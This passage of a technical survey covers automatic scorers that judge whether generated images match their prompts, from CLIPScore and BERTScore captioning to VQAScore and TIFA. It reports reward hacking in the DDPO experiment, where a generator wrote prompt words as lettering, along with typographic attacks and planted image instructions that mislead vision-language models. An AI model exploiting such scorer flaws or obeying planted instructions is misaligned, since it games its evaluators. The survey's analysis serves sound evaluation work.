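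The same sum of word vectors explains failures of binding, which means linking each attribute to its object. "A black jacket and a blue sky" and "a blue jacket and a black sky" contain the same words, so they add up to the same vector. For negation, the sum produces the wrong ranking. "A street with no bench" still includes the direction for "bench", so an image with a bench scores higher than one without.

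CLIP's networks do keep some of this information. Quantmeyer (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, located parts of the text network that process negation. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that image vectors and text vectors each carry information about binding, but that it gets lost when the scorer compares one with the other. If so, a better way of comparing the vectors might recover some of what CLIPScore misses.

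### Tests of word order and binding

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 examples built by hand. Each has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model earns the text score if it ranks the right caption higher for both images, the image score if it ranks the right image higher for both captions, and the group score if it does both.

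| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

The image score matters most for judging an image generator, because the prompt stays fixed while the images vary. CLIP scores far below chance because, when two captions have nearly the same vector, the image closer to one caption is also closer to the other, so CLIP ranks the same image first for both. Random guessing would sometimes rank a different image first for each caption. On pairs of images from the same photo series, with the same people and background, CLIP's image score was zero. Images that one generator produces from the same prompt may be about as similar to each other.

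Some of Winoground's examples are hard for reasons other than word order. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), the critique *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) found that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. These examples make Winoground a less pure test of word order, but they can't explain CLIP's low image score. If CLIP had failed all of them and guessed on the remaining 68%, it would still have scored about 17%.

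With only 400 examples, Winoground is also too small to show much about particular kinds of claim. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO, which has more than 50,000 cases. In most of them, the model must choose between a true caption and a version with two parts swapped, so guessing scores 50%. CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations such as "behind", 61% on verbs and 62% on which attribute belongs to which object. They also trained CLIP further with near-miss captions in every batch ("the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse") and called the result NegCLIP. This raised accuracy on relations from 63% to 81% and on attributes from 62% to 71%.

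Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) then showed in *SugarCrepe* that much of this improvement was probably an artefact of how the wrong captions were written. A caption in which grass eats a horse, for example, can be rejected without seeing the image. On 9 of 10 tasks from existing benchmarks, two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar, did better than all 17 CLIP models tested. For their own benchmark, they had ChatGPT write fluent and plausible wrong captions, checked them by hand, and removed examples until the text-only models did no better than chance.

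The flaw made the earlier tests too easy, so it doesn't explain CLIP's low scores on them. But it weakens the evidence for near-miss training as a remedy. On swapped captions written the old way, near-miss training raised CLIP's score from 72% to 94%. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, where people score 99.5%, the same training raised it from 63% to 76%, and ordinary further training on COCO, without any near misses, raised it to 71%.

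Newer and larger encoders improved accuracy on some kinds of caption error but not others. When the wrong caption replaced one object with another, the best CLIP models reached 97%. When it swapped two attributes, OpenAI's small model from 2021 scored 64% and the largest model in the study, with about 17 times as many parameters, scored 75%. On swapped objects, the same two models scored 61% and 62%, and no model scored above 67%. Hsieh and colleagues tested encoders only up to 2023, so later ones may do better, but in their study size and data alone led to little improvement on the hardest cases.

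Some Winoground examples depend on counting, such as distinguishing three people and two windows from two people and three windows, but none of these benchmarks has a separate counting test. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by reporting rank correlations between scorers and human ratings of generated images for eight categories of prompt. CLIPScore's correlation was lowest for prompts about numbers, at 0.22. This fits the 2023 GenEval study, where CLIPScore was worse than the detector at counting.

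### Negation

SugarCrepe leaves out negated captions because the word "no" would reveal which captions are wrong. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions in which the correct caption is sometimes a negated one. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly in 82% of cases when the right answer stated what was in the image, and in 3% when it stated what was absent. A model that ignored the image would usually do better than 3%. CLIP's errors are systematic because naming an object raises the similarity to images that contain it, whether or not "no" comes before it. If used as a reward for the prompt "a street with no bench", CLIP's similarity score would favour images with a bench.

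Part of the cause is the training data. People write captions about what an image contains, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of CLIP's training captions include a negation. Several groups have therefore continued training the text network on negated captions. *Not Just What's There* warns that this can overwrite what CLIP already does well, and proposes a separate module for negation that leaves the original weights unchanged. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) doubts that more data will be enough, because models trained on negated captions still perform poorly, and attributes this to how the models define a match between image and text. The toy model gives this view some support. Streets without benches have only the street in common, so there is no obvious direction for the "no bench" vector to point.

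The same weakness helps explain why similarity and preference scorers did so badly in the 2026 study of negated prompts.

### Writing in images, and images that match everything

Web images often contain writing that their captions repeat, as on book covers, shop signs and packaging. Reading that writing lowers the contrastive loss, so CLIP unsurprisingly learned to do it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found units inside CLIP that respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This is a typographic attack, in which writing inside an image leads a model to report the written words instead of what the image depicts.

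Image C is a milder case. It has two cats, but its lettering adds the missing direction for "three", which raises its similarity in the toy model from 0.98 to 0.99. It would then outscore a correct image that also contains a tree. Training can lead a generator to produce such lettering without anyone planning an attack.

An image can also score well without resembling the text. Freiberger and colleagues, in *CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), used optimisation to find single images that CLIP matches strongly with many different texts, although people see either nothing recognisable in them or nothing related to the texts. The low similarities in CLIPScore suggest how this is possible. Even true image-text pairs reach only about 0.4, so image vectors and text vectors must lie in rather different regions of the space, with a lot of unused room between them. If the texts had similarities of 0.5 with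 one another, a vector pointing at their average would have a similarity of about 0.7 with each, well above any true pair. Ordinary generated images are very unlikely to have such vectors, but optimisation against the score searches for them.

### Scorers trained on human preferences

Instead of taking CLIP's similarity as it comes, developers can train a scorer on people's choices between images. A rater sees two images for the same prompt $x$ and picks one. Let $y_w$ be the chosen image, $y_l$ the other, and $r$ the scorer's output. The standard loss is

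$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that people choose $y_w$. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the chosen image leads by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference matters. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the training fixes no pass mark and gives no assurance that scores for different prompts are comparable.

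PickScore, HPS and HPSv2 train CLIP further on people's choices between images generated from the same prompt. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-text model, and adds a small network that outputs the score. HPSv3, from 2025, replaces CLIP with a vision-language model.

These scorers mix consistency with taste because each label records a rater's choice, not the reason for it. A rater may choose a sharp, well-lit image B over a murky image A, and the loss then raises the score of B, the image with two cats. The mixture also shifts as generators improve. If a generator gets the count right half the time, half of all pairs have one right count and one wrong one, and the count can influence the choice. At 90% right, that share falls to 18%. In the other 82%, the counts are both right or both wrong, so raters are likely to choose by looks. Each label may therefore carry less information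 about consistency as generators improve, unless the prompts also get harder.

Preference training can make a scorer better at judging consistency. On number prompts, Kasaei and colleagues found correlations of 0.34 for PickScore, 0.47 for HPS and 0.48 for ImageReward, compared with 0.22 for CLIPScore. An aesthetic predictor that never receives the prompt reached only 0.04, so a preference for attractive images can't explain the gain. On colour prompts, ImageReward reached 0.58, but HPS (0.22) and PickScore (0.26) were slightly below CLIPScore (0.28). One possible reason is that ImageReward is built on BLIP, which can relate individual words to parts of the image before it produces a score, while HPS and PickScore are built on CLIP, which compresses the image and the text into one vector each. The images came from older Stable Diffusion models and methods built on them, so the rankings may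 differ on current models.

The tree in the toy model has a counterpart in these scorers too. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) reported that scorers based on CLIP and BLIP give richly detailed images lower scores than they deserve. The paper's explanation is that the similarity is roughly the information that image and text share, divided by the square root of the product of the information in each. Once an image shows everything in the prompt, further detail mostly enlarges the denominator, which lowers the score. Similarity treats image and text symmetrically, but consistency does not, because an image can contain any number of things the prompt doesn't mention and still be consistent with it.

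The test adds a third image to pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between images. A language model rewrote the prompt in more detail, and a recent image generator made the third image from the new prompt. A good scorer should rank this detailed image above the one people had chosen, even when it receives only the original prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs in the expected order.

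| Scorer | Chosen image above rejected one | Detailed image above chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Aesthetic predictor, no prompt | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| Combined scorer by Ba and colleagues | 66.4 | 100 |

CLIP performs close to chance on the detailed images and ImageReward is not much better, which supports the claim for those two. The evidence is weaker for HPSv2 and PickScore, which rank the detailed image first about three times in four. The detailed image also counts as the best because of how it was made, whereas the other column uses human votes. This makes the new scorer's 100% suspicious, since it was trained on images from the same pipeline and may simply recognise them. On the human votes, it does worse than PickScore.

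## Captioning the image and comparing the texts

CLIP compares an image with a text directly, whereas a captioning scorer compares two texts. A vision-language model first describes the image without receiving the prompt, and a text metric then measures how well the description matches the prompt. A developer can read the description to check whether the model reported two cats or three.

Withholding the prompt stops the captioner from repeating the prompt's claims, but it also leaves the captioner without information about which details matter. "Some cats by a bench" accurately describes image A but omits the number, the side and the colour.

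### BERTScore recall

The best-known training experiment with such a scorer used BERTScore as its text metric. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, built it on BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between token $i$ of a reference text with $n$ tokens and token $j$ of a candidate text with $m$ tokens. Then

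$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i} s_{ij}.$$

When BERTScore grades an image generator, the prompt is the reference and the caption is the candidate. Recall, $R$, is the average similarity between each prompt token and the caption token most similar to it. Precision, $P$, is the average similarity between each caption token and the prompt token most similar to it.

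Suppose, for simplicity, that a word has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.9 with a close substitute (such as "two" for "three") and 0.7 with anything else. The caption "three cats to the left of a red bench in a sunny park with a fountain" contains all nine words of the prompt, so its recall is 1. Its precision is only 0.91, because most of the added words have no good match in the prompt. Recall therefore penalizes omissions but not additions, so using it removes the penalty that image A received from CLIP for an extra tree.

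Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on twelve captioning systems from a 2015 competition, with human captions as references. They correlated each system's score with the share of its captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. The correlation was 0.89 for recall and −0.11 for precision. This shows how well each version ranks systems, but not how well it judges single captions.

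### Errors at each stage

The captioner can leave out something in the image, which produces a false fail. It can also report something that isn't there, usually an object that often appears in similar scenes. Because the captioner doesn't receive the prompt, an invented object raises recall only if the prompt happens to ask for it. These false passes should therefore be most common for ordinary scenes, such as a dining table with chairs, and rare for unusual ones, such as a toothbrush above a bus. The captioner can also report writing in the image as if it described the scene.

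Even when the caption is perfect, the score still depends on the text metric, and BERTScore reacts weakly to numbers. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), replacing "seven" with "eight" coworkers in a sentence changed the score by 0.28%, and in the wrong direction. That example came from a deliberate search for edits that BERTScore misses. In *FinNuE* (2025), Huang, Lee and colleagues tested numbers systematically, using financial sentences. "A 2% revenue increase" and "a 20% revenue increase" had a similarity of 0.97. When they changed one number at random in an otherwise fixed sentence, BERTScore ranked the nearest value above the farthest 92% of the time. When they compared changes across different sentences, accuracy fell to 67%, and for some finer edits to 48%, about the same as guessing. BERTScore therefore responds to a changed number,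 but differences in wording can easily outweigh that response.

Word order is another weak point. Zhang and colleagues tested how well BERTScore separated true paraphrases from false ones in sentence pairs with swapped words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore's recall score had an AUROC of 68.5%, which was better than the older metrics in the test but would leave many reversed relations undetected.

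The table applies the assumed similarities to possible captions of the three cat images.

| Image | Caption | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A | three cats to the left of a red bench | 1.00 |
| A | cats sitting near a red bench | 0.86 |
| B | two cats to the left of a red bench | 0.99 |
| C | three cats to the left of a red bench | 1.00 |
| C | two cats to the left of a red bench under the word three | 1.00 |

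The wrong number in image B lowers its score by 0.01, while a vague caption lowers image A's score by 0.14. Image B can therefore score higher than image A just because its caption is closer to the wording of the prompt.

Both captions of image C receive full marks, although only one is false. The other correctly reports two cats and quotes the lettering, but recall still matches the "three" in the quote with the "three" in the prompt. (BERT's vectors depend on context, so the real match would be somewhat weaker.) This loophole would therefore partly remain even if the captioner never mistook writing in an image for fact.

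This method scores prompts with a negation incorrectly, much as CLIP does. A caption for a correct image of "a street with no bench" is unlikely to mention a bench, so an image with a bench, whose caption does mention it, scores higher.

### The DDPO experiment

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of scorer as a reward. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise from it in many small steps, and the paper's training method, DDPO, makes the steps that led to high-reward images more likely. The team started from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and had LLaVA, an open vision-language model, answer the question "what is happening in this image?" The reward was the BERTScore recall between the prompt and LLaVA's answer.

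Every prompt combined one of 45 common animals with one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The generator produced 256 images in each round. The training procedure rescaled each prompt's rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so BERTScore's narrow range was not a problem in itself. But rescaling also magnifies differences that come only from LLaVA's choice of words, and training has to average these out over many images.

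The images came to match their prompts much more closely. The original model had never produced a successful image for some prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike". It would probably not have improved if trained on that prompt alone, because no image would have earned a higher reward for success. Black and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the model learned from the other prompts. The improvement also extended to animals and activities outside the training set, such as a capybara washing dishes and a duck taking an exam. The evidence is sample images and the rising reward, without ratings from independent judges, although readers can easily see whether an image shows an animal on a bicycle.

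Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, although no prompt specified that style. Black and colleagues suggest two explanations. Pictures of animals doing human activities are more often drawings than photographs, so the generator may have moved towards its training images. Alternatively, LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, in which case an equally correct photograph would have received a lower reward. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A cartoon of a bear playing chess is still consistent with its prompt, so the change in style alone is not a consistency error.

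Training on counts failed more clearly. For prompts of the form "n animals", the generator learned to write text that loosely resembled the prompt instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. This is a typographic attack, like the paper label on the apple, and the generator learned it because it raised the reward.

The weaknesses of the two stages help explain this result. A captioner may well describe both six and eight turtles as "a group of turtles", so drawing the right number would add almost nothing to the reward, while lettering in the image can put the word "six" directly into the caption. Black and colleagues blame LLaVA's susceptibility to writing, which is probably right, but a caption that accurately quoted the lettering could also have raised BERTScore recall.

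The researchers knew of no general remedy, so they looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before the images began to deteriorate. Although the reward needed no human labels, people still had to judge when it stopped being reliable.

### Writing in images since 2023

Current vision-language models still make this mistake. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes successful attacks on models that generate text, including ones where the misleading words fit naturally into the scene. Some attacks put an instruction in the image, and the model carries it out instead of its original task. In principle, such an instruction could control the caption that a captioning scorer generates. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), SCAM is the largest set of real-world examples, and accuracy fell by an average of 26% across the 99 vision-language models tested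 on it.

The image encoder may be part of the cause. Many vision-language models use CLIP's, which learned from captions that repeat the writing in their images. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identified the parts of the encoder that respond most to writing. Changing how those parts operate, without retraining, substantially improved several recent models' answers to questions about images with misleading text.

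Most of this evidence comes from classification and question answering, so it doesn't show how often a current captioner would put "six" in its description of eight turtles. It does suggest that a better captioner isn't necessarily safe from being misled by writing in the image. A scorer also can't ignore all writing, because it has to read the sign when the prompt asks for a shop sign with a particular name.

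### A language model as the judge

Because BERTScore hardly distinguishes "two" from "three", a language model can compare the texts instead. *LLMScore* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined this with a more detailed description of the image. BLIP-2 wrote a one-sentence caption of the whole image, and GRiT, a model that describes regions, listed each object with its bounding box. GPT-4 merged these into one description, compared it with the prompt, and produced a score and an explanation.

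One version of the scoring rule averages the share of requested objects that appear in the description and the share of requested attributes that do. If the objects in the running example are cats and a bench, and the attributes are "three" and "red", image B's description contains both objects but only one attribute. It therefore scores 0.75 out of 1, which is a much clearer drop than 0.01. The rule has no separate term for relations such as "to the left of".

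The human study covered 2,400 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E 2. Each image had two raters, and agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.62. The table shows Kendall's tau between each scorer's scores and the human ratings of how well the image matched the prompt. BLIP-ITM is a matching score from the BLIP family of models.

| Prompts | Generator | CLIP | BLIP-ITM | LLMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
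| Two objects with attributes | Stable Diffusion | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Two objects with attributes | DALL-E 2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Contrasting attributes | Stable Diffusion | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Contrasting attributes | DALL-E 2 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| DrawBench | both | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

LLMScore's lead is largest where the scorer has to link attributes to objects. Another comparison suggests that much of this lead comes from the judge. On general prompts, GPT-4's descriptions gave a tau of 0.28 when GPT-4 also judged them, but only 0.11 with CLIP's text similarity and 0.03 with METEOR, an older word-matching metric. Lu and colleagues didn't include BERTScore recall in this comparison, and it might have done better than CLIP or METEOR because it doesn't penalize long descriptions.

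Agreement with raters was mostly lower when they counted the errors in each image instead of rating how well it matched the text. GPT-4 agreed with the error counts no better than GPT-3.5 did, with a tau of 0.21 against 0.22. The raters also counted unrequested objects as errors, so this task measured more than consistency. Even a more capable judge cannot detect an object that the image description leaves out.

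### Scoring the prompt without writing a caption

Two methods from 2026 keep the captioner but dispense with both the written caption and the text metric. *PromptEcho* (2026) gives a vision-language model the image and a request to describe it, then measures how probable the model finds the prompt as the description. *Read It Back* (2026) uses the same idea. For an image $I$ and a prompt with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_T$, the reward is the average log-probability,

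$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(c_t \mid I, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}).$$

Scoring the probability of the prompt given the image separates "two" from "three" more sharply than comparing a caption with the prompt, where the wrong number can score almost as well as the right one. If the model gives "three" a probability of 0.9 for image A and 0.05 for image B, that token's log-probability falls from −0.1 to −3.0. The number also always counts towards the score, even if a caption would have been too vague to mention it, because the model assigns a probability to every word of the prompt.

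The reward still depends on what the model recognises in the image. If the lettering in image C makes "three" more probable, it raises the reward even though the model writes no caption. Some words are also easy to predict from the text alone. After "to the left", the model gives "of" a high probability whatever the image shows, so including such words makes the average less sensitive to the image.

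### Cycle consistency

Captioning an image and comparing the caption with the prompt completes a cycle from text to image and back to text. The cycle can also start from an image and be used to score its caption. A text-to-image model generates a new image from the caption, and a similarity model compares the new image with the original. If the caption is accurate and detailed, the two images should look alike.

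In *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) used both directions to create training data for a scorer. For each prompt, they compared generated images by how closely LLaVA's captions of them matched the prompt. For each photograph, they compared captions by how closely Stable Diffusion 3's reconstructions matched the photograph. This produced 866,000 comparisons without human labels. They used these to train CycleReward, a scorer based on BLIP, with the same pairwise loss that preference scorers use.

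The raw cycle score agreed with human choices between images 55% to 61% of the time, and the version of CycleReward trained on both directions agreed 61% to 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These results come from samples of 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The trained scorer does better partly because a single reconstruction can mislead. In one example, the caption described an image of a red bird, but the reconstruction showed a typical bird in the centre of the frame. Its layout was closer to an image of a blue bird, so the raw score picked the wrong image, while CycleReward picked the right one.

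Those human choices reflect taste as well as consistency. GenAI-Bench is a better test because its raters judged fidelity to the prompt. The table shows how often each scorer ordered pairs of GenAI-Bench images as the raters did. It also shows the Winoground image score, for which guessing gives 25%. VQAScore is based on a vision-language model's answer to whether the image shows the text.

| Scorer | GenAI-Bench | Winoground image score |
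|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 49.73 | 11.20 |
| Raw cycle score | 52.52 | 17.50 |
| CycleReward, both directions | 55.52 | 16.75 |
| ImageReward | 56.70 | 15.25 |
| VQAScore, largest version | 64.13 | 56.25 |

Cycle consistency is therefore only a modest improvement on CLIPScore for judging generated images. Replacing parts of the cycle hardly helped. A scorer trained only on the image comparisons reached 55.5% on GenAI-Bench with BERTScore as the text metric and 55.2% with the sentence-embedding model that Bahng and colleagues chose. Using either of two newer captioners instead gave 53.1% and 54.5%.

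CycleReward looks much stronger on long captions, with 60.5% on the DetailCaps benchmark against 50.2% for VQAScore. But the benchmark's reference scores are averages from three vision-language models, so these figures measure agreement with other models rather than with people. The image-to-image direction is attractive for training captioning models because a caption with very little detail can't score well. *CycleCap* (2026) uses this direction directly as its reward.

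Bahng and colleagues also used their image comparisons to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, making the preferred image in each pair more likely and the other less likely. On T2I-CompBench, the score for spatial relations rose from 11.5 to 16.6 and the score for colour from 37.0 to 42.4, but the score for numbers rose only from 44.8 to 45.2. Comparisons based on the similarity of two texts probably teach little about counting, although the training prompts may also have contained few counts.

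## Asking a vision-language model questions about the image

A caption can leave out a detail that determines whether an image matches its prompt. A scorer can avoid this by asking a vision-language model about the detail directly. Some scorers put the whole prompt into a single question, and others split it into parts and ask about each one.

### One question about the whole prompt

VQAScore uses a single question. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, inserted the prompt into the sentence "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." Later versions use nearly the same words, such as "Does this image show {prompt}?" A vision-language model produces an answer by giving every possible next token a probability, and VQAScore is the probability of "Yes". For an image $I$, a prompt $t$ and the question $q(t)$,

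$$\text{VQAScore}(I, t) = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid I, q(t)).$$

The probability a model gives to "Yes" carries more information than its written answer. Suppose that probability is 0.97 for image A and 0.70 for image B, which has only two cats. The written answer is "Yes" for both, so a scorer that used it would pass both images, even though the probabilities rank A above B.

Scoring with a model's answer probabilities rather than its yes-or-no answers matters because many models lean towards yes. When Lin and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, about parts of the Winoground captions, it answered "Yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "No". In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same but replaced each probability from a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, with a plain yes or no. The Winoground group score fell from 64.8% to 48.5%, and the rank correlation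 with human ratings on GenAI-Bench fell from 0.546 to 0.513.

VQAScore doesn't tie its probability to human acceptance rates, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of people would accept the image. A developer who needs a pass mark has to set it with labelled images. The score also doesn't show which part of the prompt the image fails to match.

Lin and colleagues also trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, which encodes the image and question together. LLaVA-1.5 processes the image first, so its internal representation of the image can't depend on the question. CLIP-FlanT5's Winoground group score was 46.0%, compared with 29.8% for LLaVA-1.5. The two models had the same image encoder and training recipe, but their language models differed in other ways too, and FlanT5 had already trained on more than 400 language datasets. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of encoding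 the image and question together. VQAScore has since reached 75.5% with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 85.5% for people.

### Fine-tuned judges and written rubrics

VQAScore uses a vision-language model without fine-tuning it for the task, but developers can also fine-tune one specifically to check whether an image matches its prompt. An outcome reward model (ORM) is fine-tuned in this way. Like VQAScore, it takes an image and its full prompt and answers whether they match, and the probability of "Yes" becomes the reward. It is called an "outcome" model because it scores the finished image rather than the steps that led to it.

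UnifiedReward, another fine-tuned vision-language model, writes its assessment as text. It can score one image or choose the better of two. Because it was trained on human preferences, its judgments reflect both image-text consistency and people's taste, like those of PickScore and ImageReward.

Fine-tuning a scorer doesn't always bring it closer to human ratings. Ramos and colleagues compared VQAScore with DynEval, a fine-tuned evaluator, using the same base model (Qwen3-VL-4B) for both. DynEval's rank correlation with human ratings was much higher on TIFA160, a set of 800 generated images (0.802 versus 0.658). VQAScore's was higher on GenAI-Bench (0.628 versus 0.595) and on RichHF-18K, another set of rated images (0.607 versus 0.546). A fine-tuned scorer also has to be retrained to use a newer base model, while VQAScore can switch without further training. Moving from CLIP-FlanT5 to Qwen3-VL-4B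 raised VQAScore's correlation on GenAI-Bench and RichHF-18K but lowered it on TIFA160, from 0.695 to 0.658.

A third option is to leave the model unchanged and give it written rules. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, call these rules rubrics. One might be "the image contains the number of objects that the prompt requests". The judge returns a probability of "Yes" for each rule $r_j$, and the reward for image $y$ and prompt $x$ is a weighted sum:

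$$s(x, y) = \sum_{j} w_j \, P(\text{“Yes”} \mid r_j, x, y).$$

The method learns the rules and the weights from 256 pairs of images in which people had chosen the better one. A vision-language model generates an explanation for each choice and turns the explanations into reusable rules. The judge scores both images in every pair under every rule. A regression then finds weights that make the chosen image score higher. It uses the same pairwise loss as preference scorers, plus a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero. Next, the vision-language model generates new rules from the pairs that the reward still ranks wrongly, and the regression runs again.

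A developer can trace a low reward to a particular rule, which isn't possible with a single score from a fine-tuned model. But the weights come from people's choices between images, so a rule about lighting can get a large weight if it predicts those choices. The figure of 256 pairs also understates the human labels involved, because Kao and colleagues used an existing reward model to find pairs with a clear preference, and such models are usually trained on far larger sets of human choices.

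These rules are the same for every prompt, so a judge applying a rule about the number of objects must work out that the prompt requires, for example, three cats, and then count them. The alternative is to write new questions for each prompt.

### TIFA's generated questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 to write the questions. GPT-3 extracts the elements of the prompt and sorts them into 12 categories, such as object, activity, colour and counting. It then writes two questions for each element. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", one question is "are there three dogs?" and the other is "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.

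Some of these questions are bad, so a second language model, UnifiedQA, answers each one from the prompt alone. TIFA keeps a question only if UnifiedQA's answers agree with GPT-3's, both with and without the list of choices. Hu and colleagues checked 1,000 of the remaining questions by hand and found only 7 unreasonable ones. This check doesn't show that the questions cover the whole prompt.

A vision-language model then answers the questions about the image. If $a_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$ and $\hat a_i$ is the model's answer, the score is the share of correct answers:

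$$\text{TIFA}(I, t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. The prompt "three cats to the left of a red bench" has five elements, so it could produce ten questions. Image B fails the two about the number of cats and scores 0.8. A person would reject the image, but the list of answers shows what is wrong with it.

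TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgments, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore and 0.34 for scorers that caption the image. mPLUG, the recommended question-answering model at the time, couldn't choose from a list directly, so it wrote a free-form answer and a sentence-embedding model picked the most similar choice. This extra step can add errors, especially for numbers, which embeddings often separate poorly.

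### Questions that depend on each other

Treating every question as independent causes a problem when an object is missing. Suppose an image shows three cats beside a red car, but no bench. "Is the bench red?" has no sensible answer, but a model that is biased towards "Yes", or that responds to the red car, may answer "Yes" and give the image credit for the colour.

Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), a method from 2023, breaks the prompt into small units (an object, an attribute of an object, or a relation between two objects), turns each unit into a yes/no question, and records which questions depend on others. For a prompt that places cats on a red bench, "Is the bench red?" depends on "Is there a bench?", and "Are the cats on the bench?" depends on both the cats and the bench being present. If the answer to "Is there a bench?" is no, a yes to either dependent question scores zero.

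Splitting a sentence can also remove context that its parts need. Lin and colleagues tried DSG on the Winoground caption "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily". The questions included "is the someone talking on the phone?", which doesn't specify which person. If the image shows the happy person on the phone, it may contain every part of the description even though the full caption is false.

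Ramos and colleagues measured this loss by generating questions both through DSG's intermediate units and directly from the full caption. The Winoground group score was 44.8% with the units and 65.8% without them. With the units, captions that had the same words in a different order produced heavily overlapping and sometimes identical questions. A question-answering model can't separate two captions if it receives the same questions for both. Negated captions did even worse, because 47% of them produced no units.

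### Soft-TIFA and the two means

Kamath and colleagues avoided missing questions by generating the prompts and questions from the same templates. Their scorer for GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA, uses exactly one question per atom. It also uses probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers, as VQAScore does. The table shows Soft-TIFA applied to image B, with invented probabilities.

| Atom | Question | Expected answer | Its probability |
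|---|---|---|---|
| cats | Are there any cats in the image? | yes | 0.98 |
| three | How many cats are in the image? | three | 0.10 |
| to the left of | Are the cats to the left of the bench? | yes | 0.97 |
| red | What colour is the bench? | red | 0.99 |
| bench | Is there a bench in the image? | yes | 0.95 |

If $p_i$ is the probability of the expected answer to question $i$, Soft-TIFA can combine the probabilities with either of two means:

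$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}.$$

The arithmetic mean for image B is 0.80, which matches the four correct atoms out of five. The geometric mean is 0.62, because it multiplies the probabilities, so one low value pulls down the whole score. For image A, where "three" has a probability of 0.96, both means are 0.97. The arithmetic mean therefore estimates the share of correct atoms, while the geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the whole prompt is correct.

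The geometric mean drops sharply only when the model gives an atom a probability very close to zero. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, a generator drew the wrong numbers of bicycles and cows. Qwen3-VL gave each requested number a probability below one in ten million. The geometric mean was 0.01, while the arithmetic mean was still 0.71. If a model instead gave each number a probability of 0.10, the geometric mean for the same image would be about 0.5.

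A single failed atom also lowers the score less when the prompt is longer. If one atom has a probability of 0.10 and all the others 0.97, the geometric mean is 0.45 for three atoms, 0.62 for five and 0.77 for ten. People would reject all three images. An average of such scores over a whole benchmark will therefore tend to exceed the share of images that people accept.

Kamath and colleagues did find such an excess. The table compares human scores with Soft-TIFA's on GenEval 2, in percent.

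| Generator | Atoms, people | Atoms, AM | Whole prompts, people | Whole prompts, GM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | 40.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3 | 50.1 | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 64.5 | 66.3 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
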